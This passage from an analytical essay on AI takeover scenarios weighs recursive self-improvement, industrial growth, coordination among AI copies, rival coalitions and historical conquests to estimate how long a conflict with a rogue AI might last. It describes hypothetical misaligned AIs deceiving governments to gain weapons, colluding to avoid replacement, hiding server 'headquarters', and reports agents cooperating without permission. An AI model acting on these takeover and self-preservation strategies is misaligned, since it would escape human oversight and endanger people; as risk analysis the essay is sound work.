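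Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a similar test to current systems. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling every year, which implies that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. They also estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, by about 6.5 points. For the process to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 6.5 points must raise research effort about 2.7 times, or roughly 15 per cent more research productivity for each point.

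The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, but passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

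Other company figures show rapid change too. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's report, Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues add that the code each Anthropic engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, so Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more relevant. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

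Independent tests have had less dramatic results. METR used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work. It then asked six AI models to improve on a highly optimised version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, early gains from automation may be large but are little guide to how long they will continue.

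A lead can still widen when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year, even if the growth curve kept its basic shape. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and similarly finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. It also finds that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. The 15 per cent threshold is therefore a poor warning sign of a widening lead. A more useful measure would be how much faster the leading company is producing better models than its rivals are. The figures on code and productivity don't establish a tenfold difference, or anything close to one.

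### Bottlenecks and the time each round takes

Many critics doubt that AI could keep speeding up its own development. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys their objections, which include doubts about the assumed growth rates and shortages of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues show how a rapid gain can stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Further improvements to that process save almost nothing until the other improves too.

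The computing power needed for experiments is another likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million digital researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. Some better algorithms also bring their full benefit only in very large training runs. Both problems would be worse for a rogue AI running on a small number of stolen chips. It could copy itself and search for ways to work more efficiently, but it would struggle to train a much better successor.

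Even with plenty of chips, each round of improvement takes time. Ord calls the time between one round and the next the "generation time". He shows why it matters with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which digital researchers design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the computers become infinitely fast after four years. This happens only because the generation time falls towards zero. If it can never fall below, say, a month, ability can still grow very quickly, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

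Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, months to design a better way to train a model, and seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. The fastest kinds of improvement change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out soon. Ord thinks it plausible that AI progress would speed up as machines replaced people in this work, settle at a much faster exponential pace, and eventually level off.

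Generation time also affects how much a short lead is worth. A developer three months ahead can complete 13 weekly rounds of improvement before its rival begins. With the same lead, if a useful round takes six months, the rival may begin before the leader has finished one, and the leader may have nothing new to use. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, so they could see whether such a lead was becoming more dangerous.

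### Whether the leader could stay ahead

People who expect gradual change doubt that one project could keep enough of its progress to itself to gain a decisive lead. Paul Christiano expects economic growth to pass through 30 per cent a year before it reaches 3,000 per cent. By the time anyone builds the most powerful AI, slightly weaker AI would already be speeding up everyone else's work. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano suggests predicting when any ambitious technology will arrive by counting how many times the economy must double first, because technologies have tended to advance together. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many skills and tools that different firms develop and trade, so one project is unlikely to outgrow all the others.

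Gradual progress in AI can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes an older model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs to 100 per cent in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the world during the industrial era. At that faster speed, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects. Kokotajlo also thought that a company could keep its discoveries secret more easily than a whole economy could.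 Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own atomic bomb. He estimated a chance of 30 per cent or more that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage, even in a gradual takeoff.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays the same. If a strong wind then pushes both cars equally, the gap in time shrinks. Similarly, if most of a leading project's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely a takeoff is spread, the harder it is for any one project to gain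 a decisive advantage.

Cotra's argument can still hold after this correction, because in her scenario the leader's own AI produces the acceleration. The leader has no such advantage if rivals can buy or copy that AI soon after it starts work. The most important disagreement between the two camps may be whether research AI spreads to rivals faster than its owner can improve it. Cotra recommends requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would narrow the leader's advantage.

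Secrecy might become easier once AI does the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay by the research institute Forethought, points out that there would be no human researchers to leak secrets or work as spies, and that a developer with much better AI could defend its computers better. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers what would happen if China stole the trained model from an American company. If takeoff were slow, or if theft remained possible well into takeoff, a large lead might never develop. But even with an identical model, China might fall behind because it has fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

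The leaders are close now, but one could still gain a decisive lead. A gap of a few months means little at today's pace, and becomes dangerous only if the leader speeds up privately and its rivals can't copy its advances in time. Christiano has accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight the US government if it can gain control of the government through lobbying and other means. He adds that he usually imagines a company that its own AI has already taken over.

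A rogue AI that had merely escaped from the leading company would be in a weaker position. The company would still have the original model, far more chips and the ability to train a successor. Unless the AI could seize computing power on a similar scale, it would start level with the company but fall several months behind, and the humans' chances would then improve the longer the conflict lasted.

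### From software to factories

An AI might win by taking over machines and weapons that already exist. If it has to build its own, its growth depends on factories, robots and power stations. Suppose AI systems run an economy that produces 0.1 per cent of world output, a little over $100 billion a year. If the rest of the world's output stays constant, the AI economy would have to double about ten times to match it, because 2^10 is about 1,000. The table shows how long catching up would take for different starting shares and doubling times.

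| AI-run share of world output at the start | Doubles every week | Doubles every month | Doubles every year | Doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 weeks | 10 months | 10 years | 30 years |
| 1% | 7 weeks | 7 months | 7 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 3 weeks | 3 months | 3 years | 10 years |

Seizing more resources at the start saves an AI much less time than growing faster does. An AI that starts with ten times as much needs only about three fewer doublings to match the rest of the world. It might also be able to win before it reaches that point. One reader of Kokotajlo's review suggests treating control of more than half of world output as an upper limit on what conquest would require, since brute force would probably be enough by then.

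The rest of the world would keep growing too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that two economies growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, the leader's share of output can keep rising. A one-year head start puts the leader ahead by a factor of two if output doubles every year, but by a factor of about 4,000 if it doubles every month. Forethought thinks a leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard. The commenter who expects fewer leaks thinks even a small country could manage this with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. An AI that had openly seized resources could hardly count on avoiding either.

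Several researchers expect doubling times of about a year once AI can do all the intellectual work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gets roughly this figure for a fully automated economy from standard data on American industry. Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure in *The industrial explosion*. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers. More productive workers might double physical output, better-run organisations might triple it, and more people in manual jobs might double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and, using current physical technology, build a copy of their factories about once a year.

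An AI at war with humans would struggle to follow this path, because the early growth comes from people who work under its direction. It would have to deceive them, pay them or force them. If it could do none of these, it would lose that early tenfold increase, which equals more than three doublings, and would have to start with whatever robots it had already captured.

Much shorter doubling times would require new technology. Davidson and Hadshar's last stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a very small scale. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and how natural resources might limit it. Nobody has built an industry that grows nearly that fast, so forecasts of a physical takeover within months are much more speculative than those based on yearly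 doubling.

Current robot production is far behind even the yearly estimate. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average. It can't grow much faster at first, because companies have to build new factories. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times present output, so production could double nearly five times before reaching the limit, which Epoch AI expects to rise. The three-year doubling time describes an industry that people run for profit, so it doesn't show how fast a fully automated one could grow.

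Other sceptics emphasise how slowly people put ideas into use. Rendall and colleagues cite the argument that even the most brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it has much effect on the economy. Political resistance may also cause delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI that ignored the law would avoid some of these delays, but it would still need machines, materials and electricity, which its opponents could try to cut off.

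### Which assumptions give days, months or years

A lead could become decisive within days only if useful rounds of improvement took hours and the AI could win with the computers, weapons and people already in place. Such short rounds are hard to reconcile with what is known about AI development, because the fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system and designing better training takes months.

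A lead in AI could become decisive within months if the leading project suddenly began improving about ten times as fast and kept the benefits private. The project would also need either a way to turn better software into power without building much, such as taking over existing industry, or physical technology that could double output every month. AI is making some research faster, and companies are only a few months apart, but there is little evidence that any project could achieve and keep a tenfold speedup.

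If an AI has to build its own industry and can double it only once a year, it would need about a decade to turn a small seizure of resources into a decisive lead. Humans might not fight it for that whole decade, because they might tolerate the build-up or fail to recognise it.

Humans could slow the AI by fighting during the build-up, but the effect would depend on how fast its industry grows. If its industry doubled every year and humans destroyed 30 per cent of its factories each year, it would grow by only 40 per cent a year and would need about 20 years, instead of 10, to match the rest of the world. If they destroyed half, it would not grow at all, and neither side would win until something changed. But if its industry doubled every month, losing half of it each year would delay the AI by only about a month.

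## Rival AI systems, copies and coalitions

A company that offers an AI model runs many copies of it at once, and its competitors run other models that are nearly as good. If some of these systems seized resources, the others might join them, resist them or do nothing. The length of the conflict could depend as much on the number of sides as on the ability of the best system.

### Whether copies would act as one

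Thousands of copies of a model might behave like a single actor because they share the same training. If training gave the model a wrong aim, every copy has it. Copies can also send each other long documents in seconds, and each can guess what another will do by working out what it would do itself in that position. Human conspirators have to agree on how to divide the spoils, and each may fear that another will betray the plot for a larger share, but copies that all aim for the same outcome in the world have nothing to divide. Carlsmith thinks they might coordinate much more effectively than groups of people do.

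Barnett doubts that copies of an AI would unite automatically. Companies adjust the same basic model for different uses, and customers give each copy its own instructions, so one copy may bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller. A copy's aims can also be about itself. Suppose an AI escapes to stolen chips that can run only half of its copies. Copies that each want to keep themselves running have a reason to fight each other, while copies that all want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible don't care which half runs.

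Even copies with identical aims have to share information, choose a plan and avoid duplicating work. Barnett points to research on why organisations become less efficient as they grow. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) expects AI systems to avoid much of this inefficiency because their parts, unlike a firm's employees, need not have private interests. For copies, that holds only if no copy's aims refer to itself.

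Humans could make it harder for copies of an AI to coordinate. An engineer who replied to Barnett suggested keeping copies on separate networks, limiting their memory and allowing only short messages in a fixed format. These barriers can fail. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another cooperated without permission. Copies that reason alike might also need few messages, since each could pick the same public event as the signal to act.

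If copies act as one, the conflict is more likely to be short, whoever wins. They could all strike on the same day, before people were ready. But they would also share weaknesses. Engineers who captured one copy could test it to learn how the rest would behave, and a trick that fooled one would probably fool the others.

### How AI could win by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, as long as there were many of them and they worked together.

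Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used to train it could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to use fewer chips per copy, so there might soon be billions of copies.

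The result depends heavily on these assumptions, which Karnofsky adapted from a report by Cotra. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. If a copy needed 100 times as much as he assumes, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. The number also depends on who has the chips. A rogue AI that had stolen 1 per cent of its developer's chips could run about 3 million copies, while the developer could run nearly 300 million on the rest, if it trusted them.

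Karnofsky doesn't expect a balance of power among companies and governments to protect people, because they may not be able to trust their own AI systems. If AI systems everywhere have aims that differ from human ones and are willing to work together, it makes little difference how many companies own them. He compares them to a population on the verge of civil war, which mostly avoids hopeless, isolated attacks until it sees a chance to act together. In the meantime, people would see a few systems steal or cheat but would carry on using AI.

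Humans could still attack the few places where most of the servers are. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AI systems would need one or more "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build weapons. Human allies might rent it in their own names, or the AI systems might pretend to do ordinary work on a company's computers. If humans discovered a headquarters early, they could probably end the conflict quickly. If they discovered it after the AI systems had acquired serious weapons, they might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries, which could lead to a long stand-off.

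### Why one party rarely holds most of the power

Barnett thinks such a united AI side is unlikely to exist while humans are still in charge. Personal wealth, national power and company revenue are all distributed unequally, but a single party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. If power among AI systems follows the same pattern, no single system will be able to overpower all the others. Millidge (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, citing the narrow gaps between competitors, the physical limits on hardware and the expected diminishing returns to extra intelligence.

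AI systems could reach 80 per cent together if they learned to coordinate almost perfectly. Barnett expects their coordination to improve gradually, so people would see AI systems forming larger and larger groups and could intervene before the harm became extreme. He thinks humans will hand over control of the world when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do. Wiser successors would then have to solve any later problem of perfect coordination. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent.

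Several readers objected to this argument. One suggested also comparing power among biological species. Humans dominate other large animals far more completely than any country dominates the rest, and no coalition of other species could reverse this. Countries consist of people with much the same abilities, so comparing countries is most useful if the leading AI systems remain similar in ability. The comparison with species is more useful if one system gets far ahead of the others, or if AI systems as a group leave humans far behind.

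The same reader doubted that people would act on visible warnings, because governments have known about climate change for decades without stopping it, and ransomware is an obvious problem that nobody has solved. Another reader asked what would happen if the coordination problem had no solution once humans had given up control. Barnett replied that when a problem is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable, smarter agents with more information will probably handle it better.

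The market might also produce less variety than Barnett expects. The engineer who proposed the message limits argued that the best model is a natural monopoly, because customers have little reason to pay for anything else. Thousands of firms might then use copies of one model. Those copies could all have the same hidden aim, even though the revenue and weapons they managed would belong to many owners.

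Barnett's comparison also describes how power is usually distributed, but a takeover requires only one exceptional moment. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, which considers competition between countries, finds it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without using it to secure lasting influence. Power therefore stays divided among many actors only if no group ever gains such an advantage and uses it.

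### Whether a rival could defend itself in time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, model the contest between the first powerful AI and the second as a race. The first prepares an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival, while the second prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence takes about 3. The first AI has struck long before the second exists in a usable form. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the second AI is ready on day 18, with 12 days to spare. With the modest uncertainty that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume about each figure, the first AI's chance of success is then only about 0.3 per cent.

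The length of takeoff doesn't appear in the condition because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. A slow takeoff doesn't protect a rival that is still two months behind at the end if an attack takes a week.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks will often take less time than defences, at least in computer networks. Suppose a rival's software has 100 flaws. If each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1 per cent chance of repairing the flaw that the attacker found. If the attacker finds 50 and the defender repairs 99, the attack still works half the time. The defender is safe only when it has found nearly all the flaws. That takes a large investment, but it may be possible for AI systems that can check all their own code.

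Extra rivals make a single winner less likely. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five is 33 per cent. The leader must also divide its resources among the attacks or make them one after another, which gives the remaining rivals time to prepare. However, the outcomes are not independent if the rivals use the same operating system or cloud provider, because the leader might defeat them all by exploiting one flaw.

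An AI may also not know that it is the leader. If a secret project is ahead of it, preparing to attack instead of defend might be fatal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect this uncertainty to encourage defence, especially when there are many rivals. Wu argues that rivals also have an easier task than the leader, because they only need to be strong enough to resist it, not to rule. This is reasonable if the leader needs months to turn a breakthrough into power, but it hardly applies to a surprise attack that works in a day.

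### Copying the attacker's strategy

The assumption that most favours the defenders comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). It is named after a proof that the player who moves second has no winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too, but both players can't win.

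Christiano makes the looser claim that people with aligned AI systems (ones that share their aims) could gain about as much lasting influence as a misaligned AI with similar resources, because whatever strategy the misaligned AI used, they could use a comparable one. A misaligned AI that controls 1 per cent of the world's resources should therefore end up with roughly 1 per cent of the influence. If it makes money by trading shares, the aligned systems can do so too, with 99 times as much to invest. Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument, and it applies only if people have already learned to build aligned AI that is as capable as the misaligned kind.

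*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* observes that humanity now has all the power, so it would have to make some mistake to lose it. People might, for instance, hand their money and companies to an AI that only appears trustworthy. After enough such mistakes, the aligned side would no longer have most of the resources, and copying its rivals' strategies would not save it.

Copying a misaligned AI's strategy can also fail when attacking is easier than defending. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a deadly germ, but the same threat would not work against software. Even if the aligned side found an equally destructive weapon to use against computers, both sides might carry out their threats, and the people would still die. The aligned side could have 99 per cent of the resources and still lose, because the people it protects are easier to kill than its enemy.

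Surprise causes a similar difficulty. If a rogue AI's best strategy is one overwhelming strike, the comparable strategy for humans is to strike it first, but they can't do that if they don't know the AI exists or where its copies are.

Humans may also restrict their own AI systems in ways that a rogue AI would not restrict itself. The AI researcher David Krueger asked in 2026 whether defeating a rogue superintelligence would require people to race to hand power to other AI systems. In an exercise he took part in, the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. People might also lose if they kept their AI systems running but let them carry out only simple orders, such as shooting at a particular robot, while their opponent planned and ran its whole campaign at superhuman speed.

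Christiano answers that an aligned AI could gather resources on its user's behalf while keeping the user in control, much as a good manager can run a company without asking the owner to approve every purchase. One critic replied that such an AI would still respect its user's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Insisting on understanding each step would make people's systems slower than the enemy's, so to keep up they would have to trust those systems with the war. If the systems turned out to be misaligned, they could win the war for their owners and then refuse to give back control.

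Krueger also asked whether people would have to keep building stronger AI indefinitely in case a rogue system was still hiding somewhere. If so, the mobilisation would never end, even if the open fighting lasted only a week. Strategy-stealing does not rule this out, because it lets the defenders keep their share of influence but does not remove the attacker. A rogue AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources could keep that share for years.

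### Coalitions against a leader and against humans

Several weaker parties can defeat a leader that none of them could resist alone. Suppose one AI project has 40 per cent of the world's military and economic power and six others have 10 per cent each. Together the six are stronger than the leader, but each would prefer the other five to do the fighting. The leader may offer one of them a generous share of the gains if it stays out of the war, but will have no reason to keep that promise once the other five are defeated. Weaker projects that understand this should unite early, if they can see how far ahead the leader is. If the leader hides its progress, they have less reason to unite until it is too late.

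Humans could belong to such a coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare two futures in which each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a single AI wins, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody with power cares about people. If many AI systems survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. That minority might bargain on people's behalf, as small countries sometimes gain influence by joining alliances. Wu suggests that even an AI that doesn't care about people might block a rival's attempt to exterminate them if it thought the extermination would benefit the rival more than itself.

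AI systems could also form a coalition against every human government. For example, the armed forces of two hostile countries might each rely on a misaligned AI that expects its government to replace it with a newer model within a year. The two AIs could exaggerate the threat from the other side until both governments gave them direct control of weapons, and then seize those weapons on the same day. Neither government would get help from its enemy's AI, even though the rivalry between the countries had seemed to guarantee that the AIs would oppose each other.

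The two AI systems would have their own commitment problem. Either could expose the plot and ask its government for a reward, such as a promise not to replace it. After a joint victory, each would have to worry about an attack by the other. Their alliance is most likely to hold if both are about to be replaced, if they can inspect each other's plans, or if they want different things and can easily divide the world. It is weakest if each has a comfortable position to lose. Barnett proposes giving AI systems legal rights partly to remove the grievance that might unite them.

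Governments could try to break up an alliance by offering one AI better terms. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the possibility that humans would play AI systems against each other, but also the risk that competing human groups would bid for an AI's allegiance. A faction losing a political struggle might release an AI against its opponents. The conflict would then divide both humans and AI systems into opposing sides, as many civil wars divide a population.

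### How rivals change the length of a conflict

Rivals make it harder for one AI to win quickly, but they may also cause a conflict to start earlier. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* suggests that if two misaligned systems are close in strength, one might confront humans first to gain resources before the other does, and that a single attack could draw in other AI systems. Humans might defeat such an early attacker quickly, as with the desperate AI systems that Sotala imagines, especially if the rival AI helped.

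If no side can win quickly, more sides could make the fighting last longer. Suppose three evenly matched AI factions fight, and it takes 25 months on average for one to fall and another 25 months for one of the remaining two to win. The war would last more than four years on average. The two weaker factions might also keep uniting against whichever was ahead, so that nobody ever won. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, treats failed bargaining among several AI systems as an existential risk in its own right.

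Humans might have little part in a war between AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who generally think several AI systems would be safer for people than one, accept that persistent fighting could make humanity a "civilian casualty". AI factions might destroy power stations to weaken each other, regardless of the effect on the cities that depended on them. Humans could also lose control in the first week, and the factions that took it could fight each other for years over it. As one reader told Barnett, a European empire could conquer territory overseas while it was at war with another European empire.

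A war among AI systems might take much less time than a human war with the same number of decisions. Another of Barnett's readers expected thinking to become about 1,000 times faster. At that speed, a year of deliberation would take about nine hours, and the factions could fight, negotiate and change sides several times before a human cabinet met. Barnett replied that AI developers often give up speed for better answers, and that GPT-4 produced text more slowly than the weaker GPT-3.5. Faster thinking would also do little to shorten a war in which each side had to build factories, move weapons and search for hidden computers. A conflict among evenly matched AI systems could therefore begin with a few days of computer attacks and continue for years with physical weapons.

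## What past conquests, wars and coups show

Nobody has fought a war against an AI, so the closest evidence on how long one would last comes from conflicts between people. The answer depends heavily on the type of conflict. Coups usually end within days, the typical war between states lasts a few months, and the typical insurgency lasts about ten years. An AI might seize command from inside a government like coup plotters, attack openly like a foreign army, hide and survive like insurgents, or do more than one of these in turn.

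### Small forces that conquered large societies

Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* disputes the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and held the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

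Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the invaders' success. Spanish soldiers in armour could still be killed, gunpowder was scarce, and Afonso's enemies had much the same technology as he did. The invaders also had more practice at conquest. Pizarro could imitate Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts along the African coast. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not need swarms of self-replicating robots or the power to persuade anyone of anything. Better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough if the AI also outmanoeuvred its enemies as thoroughly as the conquistadors did. He accepts that no AI would have practised taking over the world, but suggests greater intelligence might make up for that.

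Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Smallpox also killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people already had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

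Kokotajlo and Barnett disagree about how much an epidemic weakens a society. Kokotajlo reasons that if a small force defeats a society 10,000 times its size after disease has cut that society's strength by 90 per cent, it has still beaten an enemy 1,000 times as strong as itself. Barnett replies that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its commanders, its harvests and its ability to organise, so its strength may fall by more than 90 per cent. If it falls by 99.9 per cent, the invaders face an enemy only ten times as strong, and their victory is much less surprising. Kokotajlo at one point limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew that limit after reading three long histories.

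Afonso had no such help from disease, so Kokotajlo relies on him to show that skill and modest technology can be enough. But he is also the weakest example of conquest, because he took trading ports rather than large inland states, and his 1513 attack on Aden, which guarded the route to the Red Sea, failed.

Local allies matter more for the length of a conflict. In an online discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Another answered that the Spaniards had far more than a few hundred fighters, because many local rebels joined them, wrongly expecting to keep a privileged position afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advised one side and somehow ended up in charge.

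This is good evidence that a small force can win. It is weaker evidence that the victory would be quick, because an AI that wins through human armies can move only as fast as those armies do. Cortés had to recruit new allies and besiege Tenochtitlán for three months. Allies save time when they already command the forces that matter. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company won control of Bengal in a one-day battle after persuading Mir Jafar, who commanded much of the opposing army, to change sides.

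### One day in 1532 and the forty years after it

On 16 November 1532, Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Cajamarca and took him prisoner. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* explains that Atahualpa felt safe because he had an army of about forty thousand men nearby. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom in gold, executed him in 1533 and occupied Cuzco, the capital, later that year.

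The Spaniards captured the Inca ruler in a day, but they took forty years to end Inca resistance. They installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he rebelled in 1536 and later founded a smaller Inca state at Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains. The Spaniards did not conquer it until 1572.

The Spanish conquest of the Incas could still have failed after Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush at Cajamarca. More than three years later, Manco's army besieged Cuzco for about ten months and might have retaken it. Inca soldiers had also begun to learn how to fight men on horseback. The Incas lost their last good chance to undo the conquest when the siege failed, but they kept fighting for decades.

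The same method worked less well in Mexico. Cortés took the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage in 1519, but the people of Tenochtitlán rose against the Spaniards the following summer and drove them out with heavy losses. The Maya had no single ruler to capture because they lived in many separate towns and kingdoms. Spain began its conquest of Yucatán in 1527 and did not take the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

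Modern humanity resembles the Maya politically, because no government commands all the others and losing one would not paralyse the rest. Its infrastructure makes it more like the Inca Empire, because many countries depend on the same few cloud companies, operating systems and satellite networks. An AI that captured those might disable several governments at once. How quickly they recovered would depend on how much they could still do without those systems.

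### Wars between states

freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) measures the length of wars between states in the Correlates of War dataset, which political scientists have compiled for decades. The wars in it began between 1823 and 2003. Their median length was 139 days and their mean was 408 days, because a few very long wars raise the average. The shortest was the four-day "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, and the longest was the main phase of the Vietnam War, at 3,734 days. Wars did not become noticeably longer or shorter over the period.

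About a third of the wars ended within 74 days. The rest had a median total length of 261 days, and a tenth of those lasted more than 1,752 days, so only about one interstate war in fifteen lasted almost five years or longer. A long conflict is therefore possible in this comparison class, but not usual.

The exact numbers make the data look more reliable than they are. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz examined the dataset's 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 and found that more than 30 per cent needed a correction to at least one basic entry, such as who took part or who won. The dataset also includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so it leaves out invasions that met almost no resistance. An AI that won quickly enough might also cause few battle deaths.

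Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, tested what makes some wars longer, using hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next period. Strategy, terrain and the two sides' military capabilities affected the length of wars more than their types of government did. A later article, *Revisiting predictions of war duration*, corrected errors in the model's reported accuracy but confirmed that it predicts better than a naive model.

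They also found that wars are not "duration dependent". Once the model accounts for terrain, strategy and the other factors, a war that has lasted two years is no more or less likely to end next month than one that has lasted two weeks. In the raw figures, wars that have already lasted a while tend to have longer left to run, because lopsided wars end early and leave the harder ones behind. A new war has a median length of 139 days, but a war that has reached day 74 has a median of 187 days still to go. If a conflict with an AI were still going after three months, that would be a reason to think neither side had an easy way to win.

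They also found that strategic surprise had, on average, little effect on how long a war lasted, which is some evidence against forecasts of a sudden AI victory. In 1941, Germany surprised the Soviet Union and Japan surprised the United States, and both wars lasted years. Israel's surprise attack on Egypt's air force in 1967, however, led to victory in six days. An average over such cases is weak evidence about an attack that reached every military base in the world in the same hour, because no state has ever been able to make one.

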